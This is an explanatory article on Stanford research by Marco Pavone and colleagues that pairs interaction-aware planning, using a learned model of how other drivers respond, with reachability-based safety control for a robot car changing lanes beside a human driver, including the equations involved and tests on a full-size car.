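# Marco Pavone on interaction-aware planning and reachability-based safety for human-robot driving

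## Why a robot car needs both a prediction and a safety check

Interaction-aware planning and reachability-based safety are two methods for driving an automated car among people. The first chooses the car's motion using a model of how other drivers will respond to it, such as whether a driver in the next lane will slow down or speed up if the car edges over. The second works out in advance the situations from which another driver could force a collision whatever the automated car did, and keeps the car out of them, however unlikely the other driver is to act that way. The roboticist Marco Pavone and his colleagues at Stanford University combined the two methods in work they published between 2018 and 2020 and tested on a full-size car.

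Pavone directs Stanford's Autonomous Systems Laboratory and leads autonomous vehicle research at the chipmaker NVIDIA, according to Stanford University's profile *Marco Pavone*. Schmerling, Leung and colleagues (2018) presented the planning half of the work first, in *Multimodal Probabilistic Model-Based Planning for Human-Robot Interaction*, at the robotics conference ICRA in Brisbane. Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2018) then added the safety controller in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks*, a paper for that year's International Symposium on Experimental Robotics. Their co-authors included Mo Chen, by then at Simon Fraser University, and John Talbot and J. Christian Gerdes of Stanford's mechanical engineering department. The full version, *On infusing reachability-based safety assurance within planning frameworks for human–robot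 vehicle interactions* (Leung, Schmerling and colleagues, September 2020), extended the controller to road walls and measured how much it reduced comfort.

### Traffic weaving

All three papers use the same test task, traffic weaving. A robot car and a human-driven car start roughly side by side in adjacent lanes, and each must move into the other's lane within a short distance. Drivers face this where a highway on-ramp runs into an off-ramp. One car has to go in front, and at the start it is unclear which.

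Schmerling and colleagues put pairs of drivers in a simulator, gave them 135 meters of straight road at about 29 m/s (65 mph), and recorded who went first. When the cars started level and at the same speed, the left-lane car went first in 38.2% of trials. When the left car was 2 m/s faster, it went first in 85.7% of trials if it started 2 meters back and 66.7% if it started 6 meters back. A robot car in the right lane that always expected to go first from a level start, because that was the more common outcome, would therefore have been wrong in nearly two trials out of five. The researchers chose ambiguous starting positions, so these percentages describe hard cases, not average highway traffic.

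The Stanford planner uses a neural network that predicts several distinct responses from the other driver, each with its own probability. It keeps the responses separate because averaging a driver who speeds up to pass with one who brakes to yield would predict a driver who stays alongside, which neither does. The prediction also has to depend on the robot car's own next move, since a driver who sees the neighboring car start to yield is more likely to go.

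To show the danger of relying on one expected outcome, Schmerling and colleagues cite an accident report that Google filed with California's Department of Motor Vehicles in February 2016. On February 14, one of Google's self-driving Lexus cars pulled over to the right-hand curb of El Camino Real, in Mountain View, to prepare for a right turn. Sandbags near a storm drain blocked its path. The car stopped, waited for some vehicles to pass, angled back toward the center of the lane at about 2 mph, and hit the side of a bus passing at 15 mph. Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016), the project's own monthly account, explains that the car had detected the bus but predicted that it would yield because the car was ahead of it. The test driver, who was watching the bus in the mirror, expected the same. Insurance Journal's *Google Takes Partial Blame After Self-Driving Car Hit Bus* (2016), citing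 the filing, reports that the car hit the bus three seconds later. The collision damaged the car's left front fender, a wheel and a sensor, and Los Angeles Times' *Video shows Google self-driving car hitting bus in Silicon Valley* (2016) mentions no injuries.

Google responded by revising its software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield. This improves the software's predictions but offers no protection when a prediction about another driver is wrong. Google published the software's prediction but not the probability assigned to it, so the crash illustrates the danger of acting on one expected outcome but doesn't prove that the software considered only that outcome. Schmerling and colleagues criticized planners that do consider only one, such as a 2016 design by Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues, which assumes that the human chooses the best response to whatever the robot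 car does.

### Planner and controller

Automated vehicles usually divide driving decisions between programs that run at different speeds. In the Stanford system, the interaction planner uses the predictions to choose an intended trajectory about three times a second, and the tracking controller turns that trajectory into steering and force commands 100 times a second. The planner uses a simplified model of how the car moves. The controller's model is more accurate and includes limits on tire friction and stability, but controllers of this type often take little account of the surrounding traffic. At 28 m/s, the highway speed of the weaving task, a car covers about 9 meters between planner updates and 28 centimeters between controller updates.

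Neither the planner nor the controller is well suited to handling safety alone. Leung and colleagues argue that planners replan too slowly to catch a sudden threat and that controllers don't look far enough ahead. A follow-up paper, *Infusing Reachability-Based Safety into Planning and Control for Multi-agent Interactions* (2020), calls the result a diffusion of responsibilities, which arises because engineers typically design the two programs separately.

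Leung and colleagues give three reasons why a planner that relies on predictions cannot ensure safety by itself. The first is that it enforces safety only probabilistically. The planner looks for the action sequence with the lowest average cost, which includes a large penalty for collisions but also costs for harsh acceleration and the growing urgency of reaching the other lane. It can therefore still choose a plan that might cause a crash, if the chance is small enough.

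The prediction model may also miss rare but dangerous actions. Schmerling and colleagues conceded that their robot car is "essentially blind to what it has not seen in the data". They had set up their simulator to discourage reckless driving, with an alarm that sounded above 38 m/s. This gave them cleaner examples of ordinary negotiation but presumably fewer examples of the behavior that a safety system has to handle. Their planner simulates nearly 100,000 human responses in each cycle, but it draws them all from the same learned model, so simulating more would not add kinds of behavior that the model lacks.

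Finally, the simulation takes about a quarter of a second per cycle on the graphics processor they used. If a driver swerves just after an update, the planner can't start responding until the next one. Faster chips would shorten this delay but wouldn't affect the other two problems.

Frequent updates are also not enough to keep a planner safe if it considers only one possible future. Leung and colleagues simulated a controller that updated its forecast at every control step but always assumed that the human car would hold its current heading and speed. The human car instead curved into the robot car's lane. Each forecast was slightly more accurate than the last but still allowed the robot car too much room. By the time the limits on its path became strict enough, no maneuver could guarantee avoiding a collision, and the two cars hit. The reachability-based controller avoided a collision in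 the same encounter. This was one simulated run in which the human car violated the simpler controller's assumption, so it shows how the failure happens but provides little evidence of how often it would.

### Forward and backward reachable sets

One alternative to forecasting is to plan for everything the human car could physically do. The human car's forward reachable set contains all the states (positions, headings and speeds) it could reach within a given time. If the robot car's planned path stays out of that set, the two cars cannot collide within that time.

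The set of positions the human car could reach grows quickly. Suppose, for simplicity, that a driver can speed up or slow down by as much as 6 m/s². The human car's possible positions along the road span 6 meters after one second and 54 meters after three, and steering can put the car in either lane. In traffic weaving, the robot car has to move into the lane that the human car is leaving, and the set soon covers every way of making that move. Planners can limit the set's growth by looking only a short time ahead and recomputing often. But safety then depends on the planner's next update arriving in time, which was the original problem.

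This excess of caution comes from an implicit assumption that the robot car won't be able to react to the human car. The planner fixes a whole path now and requires that path to be safe against every possible motion of the human car, but the robot car will see where the human car goes and can brake or swerve in response.

The backward reachable set takes those later reactions into account. The calculation starts from the states in which the two cars overlap and works backward in time. At each step it adds the states from which the human driver has some action that leads into the set whatever the robot car does. When the set stops growing, it contains every state from which the human driver could force a collision. From any state outside it, the robot car can avoid a collision whatever the human does. The method is still cautious because it treats the human as a worst-case opponent. The calculation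 is slow, so Leung and colleagues do it in advance and store the result as a table, which the car can consult almost instantly whichever planner it uses.

Leung and colleagues note that a robot car is unsafe close behind a slower human car in the same lane, because the human might brake abruptly. Suppose the robot car travels at 12 m/s, the human car travels at 8 m/s, and both can brake at up to 6 m/s². A car's stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice its braking rate, which gives 12 meters for the robot car and 5.3 meters for the human car. If both brake fully at the same moment, the robot car still travels 6.7 meters farther than the human car. If the gap is smaller than that and the robot car has no room to swerve, a collision is unavoidable. The backward reachable set at these speeds consists of those smaller gaps.

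The Stanford controller summarizes such facts in a single number, the value function V, which is zero or less inside the set. In this example V can be read as the gap minus the gap needed:

V = gap − (12² − 8²) / (2 × 6) = gap − 6.7 meters

At a gap of 10 meters, V is 3.3, which means the cars would stop 3.3 meters apart. At a gap of 5 meters, V is −1.7, which means the robot car would need 1.7 more meters of road to stop in time.

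The forward set requires a larger gap between the same two cars. If the robot car plans to hold 12 m/s for the next two seconds, it would cover 24 meters. The human car could stop after 5.3 meters, so the plan passes only if the gap is at least 18.7 meters. Checking three seconds ahead raises the requirement to 30.7 meters. The backward set requires 6.7 meters however far ahead the check extends, because the robot car does not have to hold its speed after the brake lights come on.

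That figure assumes that the robot car brakes without delay. If it had to wait a third of a second for the next planner update, it would travel another 4 meters first, and the gap needed would rise to 10.7 meters. Waiting for the next controller update would add only 12 centimeters, which is a good reason to put the safety check in the controller. The Google car was moving so slowly that at the same braking rate it could have stopped within about 7 centimeters. As long as the bus kept its course, the car could have avoided the collision by braking almost until the moment of contact, even without a better prediction of what the bus driver would do.

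A safety check cannot drive the car alone, though. At a gap of 10 meters, it permits the robot car to hold its speed, brake or speed up slightly, but it gives no basis for choosing among them. In traffic weaving, it cannot predict whether the human is about to yield, or whether a nudge toward the lane line would settle who goes first. The robot car needs the prediction to make those choices. In *On Safe and Efficient Human-robot Interactions via Multi-modal Intent Modeling*, presented at a 2019 workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Pavone described the aim of the combined system as safety even when other cars defy the robot's expectations, "without unduly sacrificing performance". That wording allows some loss of performance, but a check that always required a wide margin would never let the robot car change lanes, because two cars side by side are one sharp swerve away from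 a crash.

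## Predicting how the other driver will respond, and planning with it

Schmerling and colleagues trained a neural network on recordings of people driving against each other to predict how the other driver will respond, without an explicit theory of what drivers want. The interaction planner uses these predictions to compare thousands of candidate plans for the robot car.

### The prediction model

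The network's input, x, consists of the motion of both cars since the encounter began and one candidate plan for the robot car, written as 15 actions at intervals of 0.1 seconds. Its output is a probability distribution over y, the human car's actions during the same 1.5 seconds. Each action is a pair of accelerations, one along the road and one across it. At highway speed, these correspond closely to what a driver does with the pedals and the steering wheel.

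The network is a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), which learns a distribution over outputs for each input with the help of a hidden variable, z. The prediction is a weighted sum over the values of z:

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(y | x, z) p(z | x)

The term p(z | x) is the probability of each broad kind of response, given the history and the robot car's plan, and p(y | x, z) is the distribution of detailed action sequences within that kind. Suppose that for some plan the network assigns 70% probability to a value of z for braking and 30% to one for accelerating. Then in about 70 of every 100 sampled responses the driver will brake, in about 30 the driver will accelerate, and none will fall in between.

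Nobody labels the values of z in advance. Ivanovic, Leung and colleagues (2020) report in a later tutorial, *Multimodal Deep Generative Models for Trajectory Prediction*, that the group allowed 25 values and that the trained network gives significant probability to only a few at a time, such as those for going straight or stopping. They add that a value may not have a meaning a person can recognize.

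Since the recordings don't contain z, training uses an extra network, q(z | x, y), which infers z after seeing what the driver actually did. Training then maximizes a lower bound on the log-probability of the recorded response:

log p(y | x) ≥ E_q[log p(y | x, z)] − KL(q(z | x, y) ‖ p(z | x))

The first term is higher when the network reproduces the recorded actions well from the inferred z. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the z inferred after seeing those actions differs from the z predicted beforehand. On the road, the other driver's future actions are unknown, so the planner uses only p(z | x).

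Drivers who make the same broad choice still differ in timing. One may start to brake after 0.3 seconds and another after 0.4. Averaging their actions would produce a gradual easing off that matches neither driver, and giving every possible starting time its own value of z would require far too many values. The network therefore generates the human's actions one at a time. At each step it draws an action from a Gaussian mixture (a weighted sum of bell curves), which can put one peak at "still accelerating" and another at "foot off the pedal". It feeds that action back in before generating the next, so a sampled driver who has started to brake will usually continue.

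Schmerling and colleagues compared versions of the network on a fixed validation set. A version without the step-by-step mixtures could not reproduce the sharp change when a driver lifts off the throttle. Adding z to a version that already had the mixtures improved the prediction score only slightly. The main benefit of z was probably to sort the predictions into groups that an engineer can inspect.

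### The training data

The recordings came from 1,105 simulator trials by 19 pairs of people, who were not allowed to talk to each other. Each trial lasted about five seconds. The researchers cut the trials into about 77,000 overlapping examples from both drivers' points of view. Each pair drove an average of 58 trials, so the driving styles vary much less than you would expect from 77,000 examples.

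In most starting positions one car was 2 m/s faster but started 2, 4 or 6 meters behind, so that it would draw level after one, two or three seconds if neither driver did anything. The faster car usually went first, but less often the farther back it started:

| Faster car starts behind by | Goes first if in the left lane | Goes first if in the right lane |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 meters | 85.7% | 92.8% |
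| 4 meters | 76.2% | 86.9% |
| 6 meters | 66.7% | 76.4% |

The starting lane also affected which car went first. At every distance, the faster car went first more often when it started in the right lane, and the right-lane car went first in most of the level starts. A hand-written rule based only on speed and distance would miss this effect, but a network trained on the recordings can learn it.

### Searching for a plan

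The planner uses model predictive control (MPC), which means it optimizes a short sequence of actions, carries out the first, and optimizes again. It divides the 1.5 seconds into five windows of 0.3 seconds. In each window the robot car can hold its speed, accelerate at 4 m/s², or brake at 3 or 6 m/s², while steering toward either the left or the right lane, which makes eight possible actions. The car is already carrying out the first action while the computer plans the other four, so there are 8⁴ = 4,096 possible plans.

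The planner first samples 16 human responses to each plan and averages the costs. It then scores the best 32 plans again with 1,024 responses each:

4,096 × 16 + 32 × 1,024 = 98,304 simulated responses

This is enough to cover only fairly common responses, though Schmerling and colleagues say it covers every kind of interaction within the planning horizon. A response with a 5% probability is missing from all 16 first-round samples 44% of the time, so a plan that is dangerous under that response can score well. The second round corrects most of these errors, but a one-in-a-thousand response is still missing from all 1,024 samples 36% of the time. Even with a perfect prediction model, the planner would therefore miss some rare responses.

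The cost of each simulated future has four parts. The largest is a penalty that applies when the cars' centers are within 8 meters of each other along the road and 2 meters across it, and that grows as they get closer. The second penalizes accelerating and braking by the square of the acceleration. The third penalizes each meter between the robot car and the center of its target lane, at a rate that rises over the first 60 meters of road and then stays constant. The fourth subtracts a small amount when the cars are moving apart along the road, which favors plans that settle who goes first. The printed formula for the third part has a minus sign that would reward the robot car for staying out of its target lane, but the text describes the opposite, so the sign is presumably a misprint.

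The cost function's weights set the trade-off between safety and progress. At the full rate, each meter from the target lane adds a penalty of 500 per time step. If the cars' centers are 4.25 meters apart inside the penalty zone, which usually means the cars are touching, the penalty is 5,000. On a single time step, getting one meter closer to the target lane therefore offsets a 10% chance of that 5,000 penalty. A whole plan adds up the penalties from 15 steps, so 10% isn't the crash risk the planner would accept. Schmerling and colleagues call the cost function "rather ad hoc" and note that designers can change it without retraining the network.

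An invented example shows why the planner averages the costs of different responses instead of the responses themselves. Two cars start side by side at the same speed, and the human driver is equally likely to accelerate or brake at 3 m/s² for three seconds. If the robot car holds its speed, the human car ends up 13.5 meters ahead or behind, and the robot car can change lanes in either case. Averaging the two responses predicts that the human car stays level, so the same plan appears to end in a crash. A planner that used this average might instead brake at 3 m/s² to drop 13.5 meters behind the human car's predicted position. If the human also braked, the cars would still be side by side, with less road left. If the human accelerated, the gap would be 27 meters, and the robot car would have slowed by 9 m/s unnecessarily.

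The search scores each plan as a fixed sequence of actions, so it can't consider plans like "wait, then go if the human brakes". The robot car adapts only by replanning every 0.3 seconds. In one example, the planner chose to wait and accelerate later. Braking at once would probably have prompted the human to pass, and accelerating hard would probably have prompted the human to yield. Either would have settled sooner which car went first, but the planner rejected both because they carried a larger penalty for acceleration.

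### Trials with a person driving

Schmerling and colleagues tested the planner in the simulator with a person driving the other car, and described two trials in which each car tried to cut in front of the other. In one, the robot car moved toward the lane line and accelerated, and the human braked and changed lanes near the end of the road. In the other, both cars accelerated at first, but the human kept going, so the robot car braked and let the human pass. The robot car gave way because its predictions changed, since the cost function has no term for cooperation.

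These trials show that the planner can run in real time and change course when a driver doesn't yield, but not how often it succeeds. The researchers reported no collision rate, success rate or comparison with another planner. They argued that good weaving is nearly impossible to measure because a smooth, courteous lane change need not be the fastest or safest. That may be true of courtesy, but they could have counted collisions and missed lane changes.

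### Planning for one best response

Two years earlier, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, had built a planner that also accounts for the robot car's effect on the other driver. They assume the driver pursues a goal described by a reward function R_H. As Sadigh explains in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, this function is a weighted sum of hand-chosen features, such as distance to other cars and to the edge of the road. The researchers estimate the weights from recorded driving, a method called inverse reinforcement learning.

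On a poster about the work, Sadigh and colleagues write the planning problem as one optimization inside another, where u_R and u_H are the two cars' action sequences and x₀ is the starting state:

u_H*(x₀, u_R) ≈ argmax over u_H of R_H(x₀, u_R, u_H)

u_R* = argmax over u_R of R_R(x₀, u_R, u_H*(x₀, u_R))

The first line gives the human's best reply to each robot plan, and the second selects the plan whose reply is best for the robot car. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg, or leader–follower, game. Planning this way produced some recognizable driving habits that nobody had programmed, such as backing up slightly at an intersection to get a human driver to go first. A user study suggested that people responded as intended.

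Sadigh and colleagues treat the driver as only roughly optimal when they fit the reward function, with better actions more probable than worse ones. When they plan, they keep only the driver's best response. Schmerling and colleagues criticized this second step for considering only one outcome. Ivanovic and colleagues acknowledge that the reward-based approach has the advantage of having only a few weights to learn, so it needs less data and can carry over to new situations. A CVAE has to learn drivers' behavior from examples.

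In *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), including three of the four people who wrote the 2016 paper, criticized a different part of its design. They objected that the human's best reply depends on the robot car's whole future trajectory, which a real driver would have to see or predict exactly. In one simulation, the robot car started behind the human car in the next lane and had to merge in front of it. When their planner included the 2016 term for the robot car's influence on the human, the robot car tried to merge before it had finished passing, and the cars collided. Without that term, it passed first and then merged safely. The "human" in these tests was also a computer model and there were only a few scenarios, but the mistake follows directly from the assumption, because the planner relied on the other car making room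 before its driver had any reason to.

### Correlation and causation

A learned model can make the same mistake without anyone writing the assumption into it. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues, 2021) used the term conditional behavior prediction for models that, like the Stanford CVAE, predict other drivers' motion given a proposed trajectory for one's own car. Such models are trained on what drivers did together, but a planner must predict what a driver would do if the robot car took an action that a person in its place might not have taken.

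Suppose that drivers yield in 50 of 100 recorded encounters, and that they decide whether to yield before the neighboring car does anything. The neighbor accelerates in 40 of the 50 encounters where the driver yields and in 10 of the 50 where the driver doesn't. A model trained on these recordings will correctly learn that drivers yield in 80% of the encounters where the neighbor accelerates. But if a robot car accelerated every time, drivers would still yield only 50% of the time. Real drivers do respond to each other, so acceleration probably has some effect, but the recordings alone can't show how much of the 30-point difference it causes.

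Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, demonstrated the problem with two simulated cars approaching a crossing point from 15 meters away. The human car was moving at 8 m/s and the robot car at 5 m/s, so the human car would arrive first and had the right of way. The robot car planned to accelerate hard anyway. The conditional prediction, given that plan, was that the human car would always yield and the cars would never collide. But in 10,000 simulations in which the robot car carried out the plan, the human car sometimes didn't yield, and when it did, it slowed much later than predicted. In the model's ordinary traffic, a slow car accelerates like that mostly when the other car is already giving way, so conditioning on the whole plan selects those cases.

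They argue that a planner should use p(y | x, do(plan)), the distribution of the human driver's responses when the robot car is made to follow the plan whatever the human does. One easily checked consequence is that the later part of the robot car's plan should not affect predictions about the human's earlier actions, because a driver can't react to something that hasn't happened yet.

Tang and colleagues applied this check to Trajectron++, the 2020 successor to the 2018 model from Pavone's group. Trajectron++ handles many road users at once, uses maps, and predicts only motions a vehicle could physically make. Ivanovic and colleagues report that its average error for a vehicle's position four seconds ahead was 2.20 meters, compared with 2.73 meters for assuming that the vehicle holds its velocity. Its advantage was proportionally much larger one second ahead, where the errors were 0.07 and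 0.32 meters.

The check used six-second robot trajectories from nuScenes, a set of recorded city driving, and measured how much each two-second segment improved predictions for the first two seconds. The first segment reduced the final position error by 3.3 centimeters on average. The two later segments, which should have contributed nothing, reduced it by 1.2 and 1.1 centimeters, together about 40% of the total improvement. These distances are small, but they are averages over all traffic, and two drivers seldom want the same gap. The error could be larger when they do. Tang and colleagues did not test how the error would affect a car on the road.

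They traced the leak to the part of the network that computes p(z | x), which receives the robot car's whole plan before the prediction begins. Blocking the plan from reaching that part removed the effect and left position errors about the same. It also cut the gain in the probability score over a model without the plan from 13.4% to 4.8%. A benchmark on recorded data would therefore rank the flawed version higher, because in recordings the future does contain hints about what the other driver has already decided.

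It is less clear how far this applies to the 2018 planner. Tang and colleagues list it among models that implicitly treat the plan as an intervention, which fits its equations, where each human action depends only on the past and the robot car's next action. But the network as implemented also computes p(z | x) from the whole candidate plan. A plan that accelerates only at the end could therefore raise the predicted chance that the human yields from the start. With a plan of 1.5 seconds instead of six, less information about the future can leak into the prediction.

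Blocking the leak would not remove every misleading correlation. With dozens of trials per pair, a driver could learn that a particular partner usually gave way, and accelerate for that reason. A robot car would not know whether a stranger usually gives way. To measure the effect of the robot car's actions directly, researchers would have to choose those actions at random and record how people responded, which the 2018 experiments did not do.

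Ivanovic and colleagues acknowledge that such models may confuse correlation with causation. As remedies, they mention collecting data in ways designed to separate the two and placing a safety-preserving controller underneath the planner for when the prediction is wrong.

More recent driving research still uses leader–follower models. The survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets out the same nested best-response problem as the 2016 work. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories* (2025) uses MPC with a robot reward that depends on both drivers' actions.

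In *CARVE*, Wang (2026) tries to avoid relying on a prediction. When a safety rule rejects a maneuver, the method looks for a limited concession by another driver that would make it acceptable. It requires no concession from drivers who have priority. A driver who ought to yield can be asked to slow by up to 80% of the speed that the car could lose in five seconds. If the driver doesn't cooperate, the robot car uses its own fallback, if one exists. Of 589 recorded conflicts, changing only the robot car's maneuver was enough in 211, and adding requests to other drivers raised that to 581. The other drivers in a recording can't react to the robot car, so these figures measure how often an acceptable concession existed, not how often a driver would make it.

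## A safety controller that changes the plan as little as possible

Any prediction about another driver can be wrong, so Leung and colleagues built a safety controller that does not use one. While the car drives, the controller looks up how close the two cars are to a situation with no guaranteed escape. If they are too close to such a situation, it limits the steering and force commands that the tracking controller can choose.

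### The value function

The calculation starts from a model of how the two cars move relative to each other:

ẋ = f(x, u_R, u_H)

The state x describes where the human car is relative to the robot car and how both are moving, and ẋ is its rate of change. The robot car's controls, u_R, are its steering angle and the driving or braking force at its tires. The human's controls, u_H, are a turning rate and an acceleration. Leung and colleagues treat the human's controls as a disturbance, which is an input the controller can't command, such as wind, and assume it always takes its worst possible value.

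The value function V assigns one number to each relative state. The calculation begins by setting V to the distance between the outlines of the two cars, which is negative if they overlap. It then updates every number repeatedly:

V_new(x) = min{ V_old(x), max over u_R of min over u_H of V_old(x + f(x, u_R, u_H) Δt) }

In each short time step Δt, the robot car takes the action that leaves V highest, assuming the human will respond with the action that makes V lowest. Treating the human as moving second is the cautious assumption. The outer minimum keeps the closest approach found so far. As Δt shrinks toward zero, this rule becomes the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation, which gives Hamilton–Jacobi reachability its name.

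When the numbers stop changing, V is the smallest separation, in meters, that the robot car can guarantee. For two cars side by side in their lanes at 8 m/s, V is about 0.5, so in theory the robot car can keep them about half a meter apart whatever the human does. A V of −0.3 means a worst-case driver could make the cars overlap by 30 centimeters. The backward reachable set is {x : V(x) ≤ 0}.

If the human car were fast enough to always catch the robot car, the numbers might never stop changing and the set could keep growing. Engineers would then have to accept a guarantee that covers only a limited time. Leung and colleagues therefore gave both cars the same power, steering and friction limits.

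Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026), in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, showed that equating the unsafe set with V ≤ 0 requires a condition that earlier proofs often left out. For any state and robot action, the motions that the human can cause must form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two possible motions is also possible. Without this condition, some states where V is exactly zero are safe. The condition holds if the human's controls enter the equations linearly and have a convex range. They enter linearly in the Stanford model, so the correction probably doesn't affect it.

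### Actions that keep V from falling

V also determines which actions are safe at a given moment. The safety-preserving controls are the set

{u_R : min over u_H of ∇V(x) · f(x, u_R, u_H) ≥ 0}

The gradient ∇V lists how much V changes with a small change in each state variable, and f lists how fast those variables are changing. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives the rate at which V changes. The minimum is this rate when the human does whatever lowers V fastest. An action belongs to the set if V does not fall even then.

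Take the earlier braking example, in which the robot car travels at 12 m/s behind a human car at 8 m/s and V is the gap minus 6.7 meters. If the human brakes fully, at 6 m/s², V changes at a rate of

−12 × (1 + a/6) meters per second

where a is the robot car's acceleration. Holding speed (a = 0) lowers V by 12 meters every second, while full braking (a = −6) keeps it constant. From a gap of 10 meters, where V is 3.3, the robot car could hold its speed for just over a quarter of a second after the human started to brake. After that, only full braking would prevent a collision.

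Leung and colleagues restrict the tracking controller to the safety-preserving controls only once V falls to a safety buffer of 0.05 meters. In the braking example, holding speed for one control step of 0.01 seconds lowers V by 0.12 meters, more than twice the buffer.

### A constraint instead of an override

Earlier reachability controllers usually followed the plan until V reached its limit, then switched to the action that raises V fastest. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) used such a controller to keep a small quadrotor from hitting the ground while it learned to fly.

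Switching tends to produce violent maneuvers. In many models, the rate of change of V depends linearly on each control, so it is greatest at the controls' limits, which means full steering, full braking or both. While active, the switching controller also ignores the plan. In traffic weaving, this could turn a small nudge toward the lane line into a swerve off the road.

Leung and colleagues observed that near danger, actions other than the strongest avoidance action often preserve safety too. They therefore pass the whole set of safety-preserving actions as a constraint to the tracking controller, which picks the one that best fits the plan.

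Suppose that the robot car can steer away by an amount s and brake by an amount k, each from 0 to 1, and that an action is safe if

2s + k ≥ 1

The plan calls for no steering or braking, so the planned action is (0, 0), which is unsafe. A switching controller would apply full steering and full braking, (1, 1), because that maximizes 2s + k. The safe action closest to the plan is (0.4, 0.2), which just satisfies the constraint and is less than a third as far from the plan as (1, 1).

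The real controller minimizes the car's errors in following the planned trajectory over about two seconds, along with how abruptly the steering and force commands change, rather than this simple distance. Leung and colleagues acknowledge that this may not give the best replacement for an unsafe plan. If the human car has just blocked a lane change, for example, the prediction model might show that it would work better to yield clearly than to stay close to the original path.

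Fisac and colleagues had noted that choosing the safe action closest to the desired one would be enough in principle. They preferred the strongest action because the model of the vehicle might be wrong, and raising V as fast as possible builds a safety margin against such errors. The Stanford design gives up some of that margin for a smoother drive that stays closer to the plan.

The equation for V also limits the controller's choice within the set. Wherever V is lower than the cars' present distance, even the strongest avoidance action can only hold V steady against a worst-case driver, as full braking did in the example, and any weaker action lets V fall. In the exact theory, the controller therefore has a choice only if the cars are already at their closest or if several actions are equally good. Some of the freedom that Leung and colleagues found may have come from approximations in their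 calculation.

Later work found a way to create more room. Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, compared switching and the smallest change with a gradual rule that lets V fall, but more slowly as it approaches zero:

min over u_H of ∇V · f ≥ −γV

The designer chooses γ. With γ = 4, the robot car in the braking example could hold its speed when V = 3.3, but would have to brake at 4 m/s² when V = 1 and fully when V = 0. In a simulated blimp flight among obstacles, making the smallest change at the boundary gave smoother control than switching, though it took longer to compute. The blimp grazed obstacles under both rules because the simulation advanced in small time steps and the correction sometimes came slightly late. It avoided them under the gradual rule, which Borquez and colleagues recommend.

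### Solving the problem 100 times a second

The tracking controller has about 0.01 seconds to choose each command. Leung and colleagues adapted a controller from Gerdes's group that chooses each command by solving a quadratic program, an optimization problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Computers can solve such problems quickly and reliably.

The safety-preserving set can have a curved boundary, so the researchers replace it with a straight-line approximation around the current command:

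M · u_R + b ≥ 0

M measures how strongly each control affects the rate of change of V, and b accounts for everything else, including the human's worst action. In the invented example, M is (2, 1) and b is −1. The approximation can permit some unsafe actions far from the current command, but the steering can turn by only about 0.2 degrees in one control step, so the error is small. In theory the constraint only has to cover the next command, but the researchers apply it to the next three, or 30 milliseconds, to allow for their approximations.

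The same program limits tire force, steering angle and skidding. These limits can conflict with the safety constraint, which would leave the program without a solution. To prevent this, the researchers allow violations of the safety constraint but penalize them heavily, with a weight of 500 compared with 1 for tracking errors. The controller therefore always produces a command, though it may violate the safety constraint.

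The interaction planner still supplies a new trajectory about three times a second. For the new system, Leung and colleagues changed how it scores plans to hindsight optimization, which scores a first action by the best follow-up available in each sampled future. They made this change to encourage actions that reveal what the human intends to do.

### The cost of seven variables

The robot car's model has six variables: two for position and one each for heading, forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. The human car's simpler model has four: two for position and one each for heading and speed. Measuring the human car's position and heading relative to the robot car reduces the total from ten to seven.

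That is a lot for this method, which has to calculate V for every combination of values. Leung and colleagues used 13 values for each of the two position variables and 9 for each of the other five:

13² × 9⁵ ≈ 10 million points

The calculation took about 70 hours on an eight-core desktop processor. In the 2018 version of the work, Leung and colleagues reported about 16 hours for a grid of the same size on a faster chip. Doubling the number of values for every variable would multiply the number of grid points by 128, so the calculation would take more than a year at the slower rate.

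The grid is still coarse. Neighboring points are 2.5 meters apart along the road, 0.83 meters across it and 22.5 degrees in heading. The car estimates V between them by linear interpolation, although the safety buffer is only 5 centimeters. The table also stops at 12 m/s, so it could not have covered the original weaving task at 28 m/s.

Computation has improved since then, but mostly for smaller problems. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) describes a graphics-processor program that solves a four-variable pursuit problem in 16 milliseconds, with 31 values per variable. This is fast enough to recalculate V while a robot is moving, so the table can reflect new conditions such as a change in the wind. The program handles two to four variables. Seven variables at the same resolution would require about 27.5 billion points.

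### Tests on a full-size car

Leung and colleagues tested the system on X1, a two-ton experimental car with electronic steering, throttle and brakes, built by Stanford's Dynamic Design Lab. They reduced the average speed from about 28 m/s to 8 m/s by subtracting a constant from the cars' speeds and stretching time by a third. Stretching time reduced the required accelerations to 9/16 of those in the highway version and gave the controller a third more time to respond, so the tests were easier than highway weaving in both respects.

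The human car was virtual at first, for safety. A person drove it with a joystick, often swerving carelessly toward X1, and X1's computer received the virtual car's exact position and speed. The researchers compared three controllers: one that only tracked the plan, one that switched to the strongest avoidance action, and the new controller.

The researchers took one trial with the new controller and one with the switching controller, and simulated all three controllers from the moment V first fell below the buffer in each. The tracking-only controller did not react to the human car. The switching controller swerved far outside the lane, while the new controller braked and swerved less. The simulations kept the planned trajectory fixed, whereas the real planner would have kept updating it, so they isolate the controllers' behavior but don't reproduce a whole encounter.

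The researchers also ran trials of each controller on X1 and scored the trials on safety and comfort. They measured safety by how low V fell and by how far and how long it stayed below zero, and comfort by the average and largest g-forces on the car.

| Controller | Safety | Comfort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tracking only | Lowest on the whole, and varied widely between encounters | Highest |
| Switching | Highest | Lowest, with heavy braking and sharp swerves |
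| New controller | Almost as high as switching | Almost as high as tracking only |

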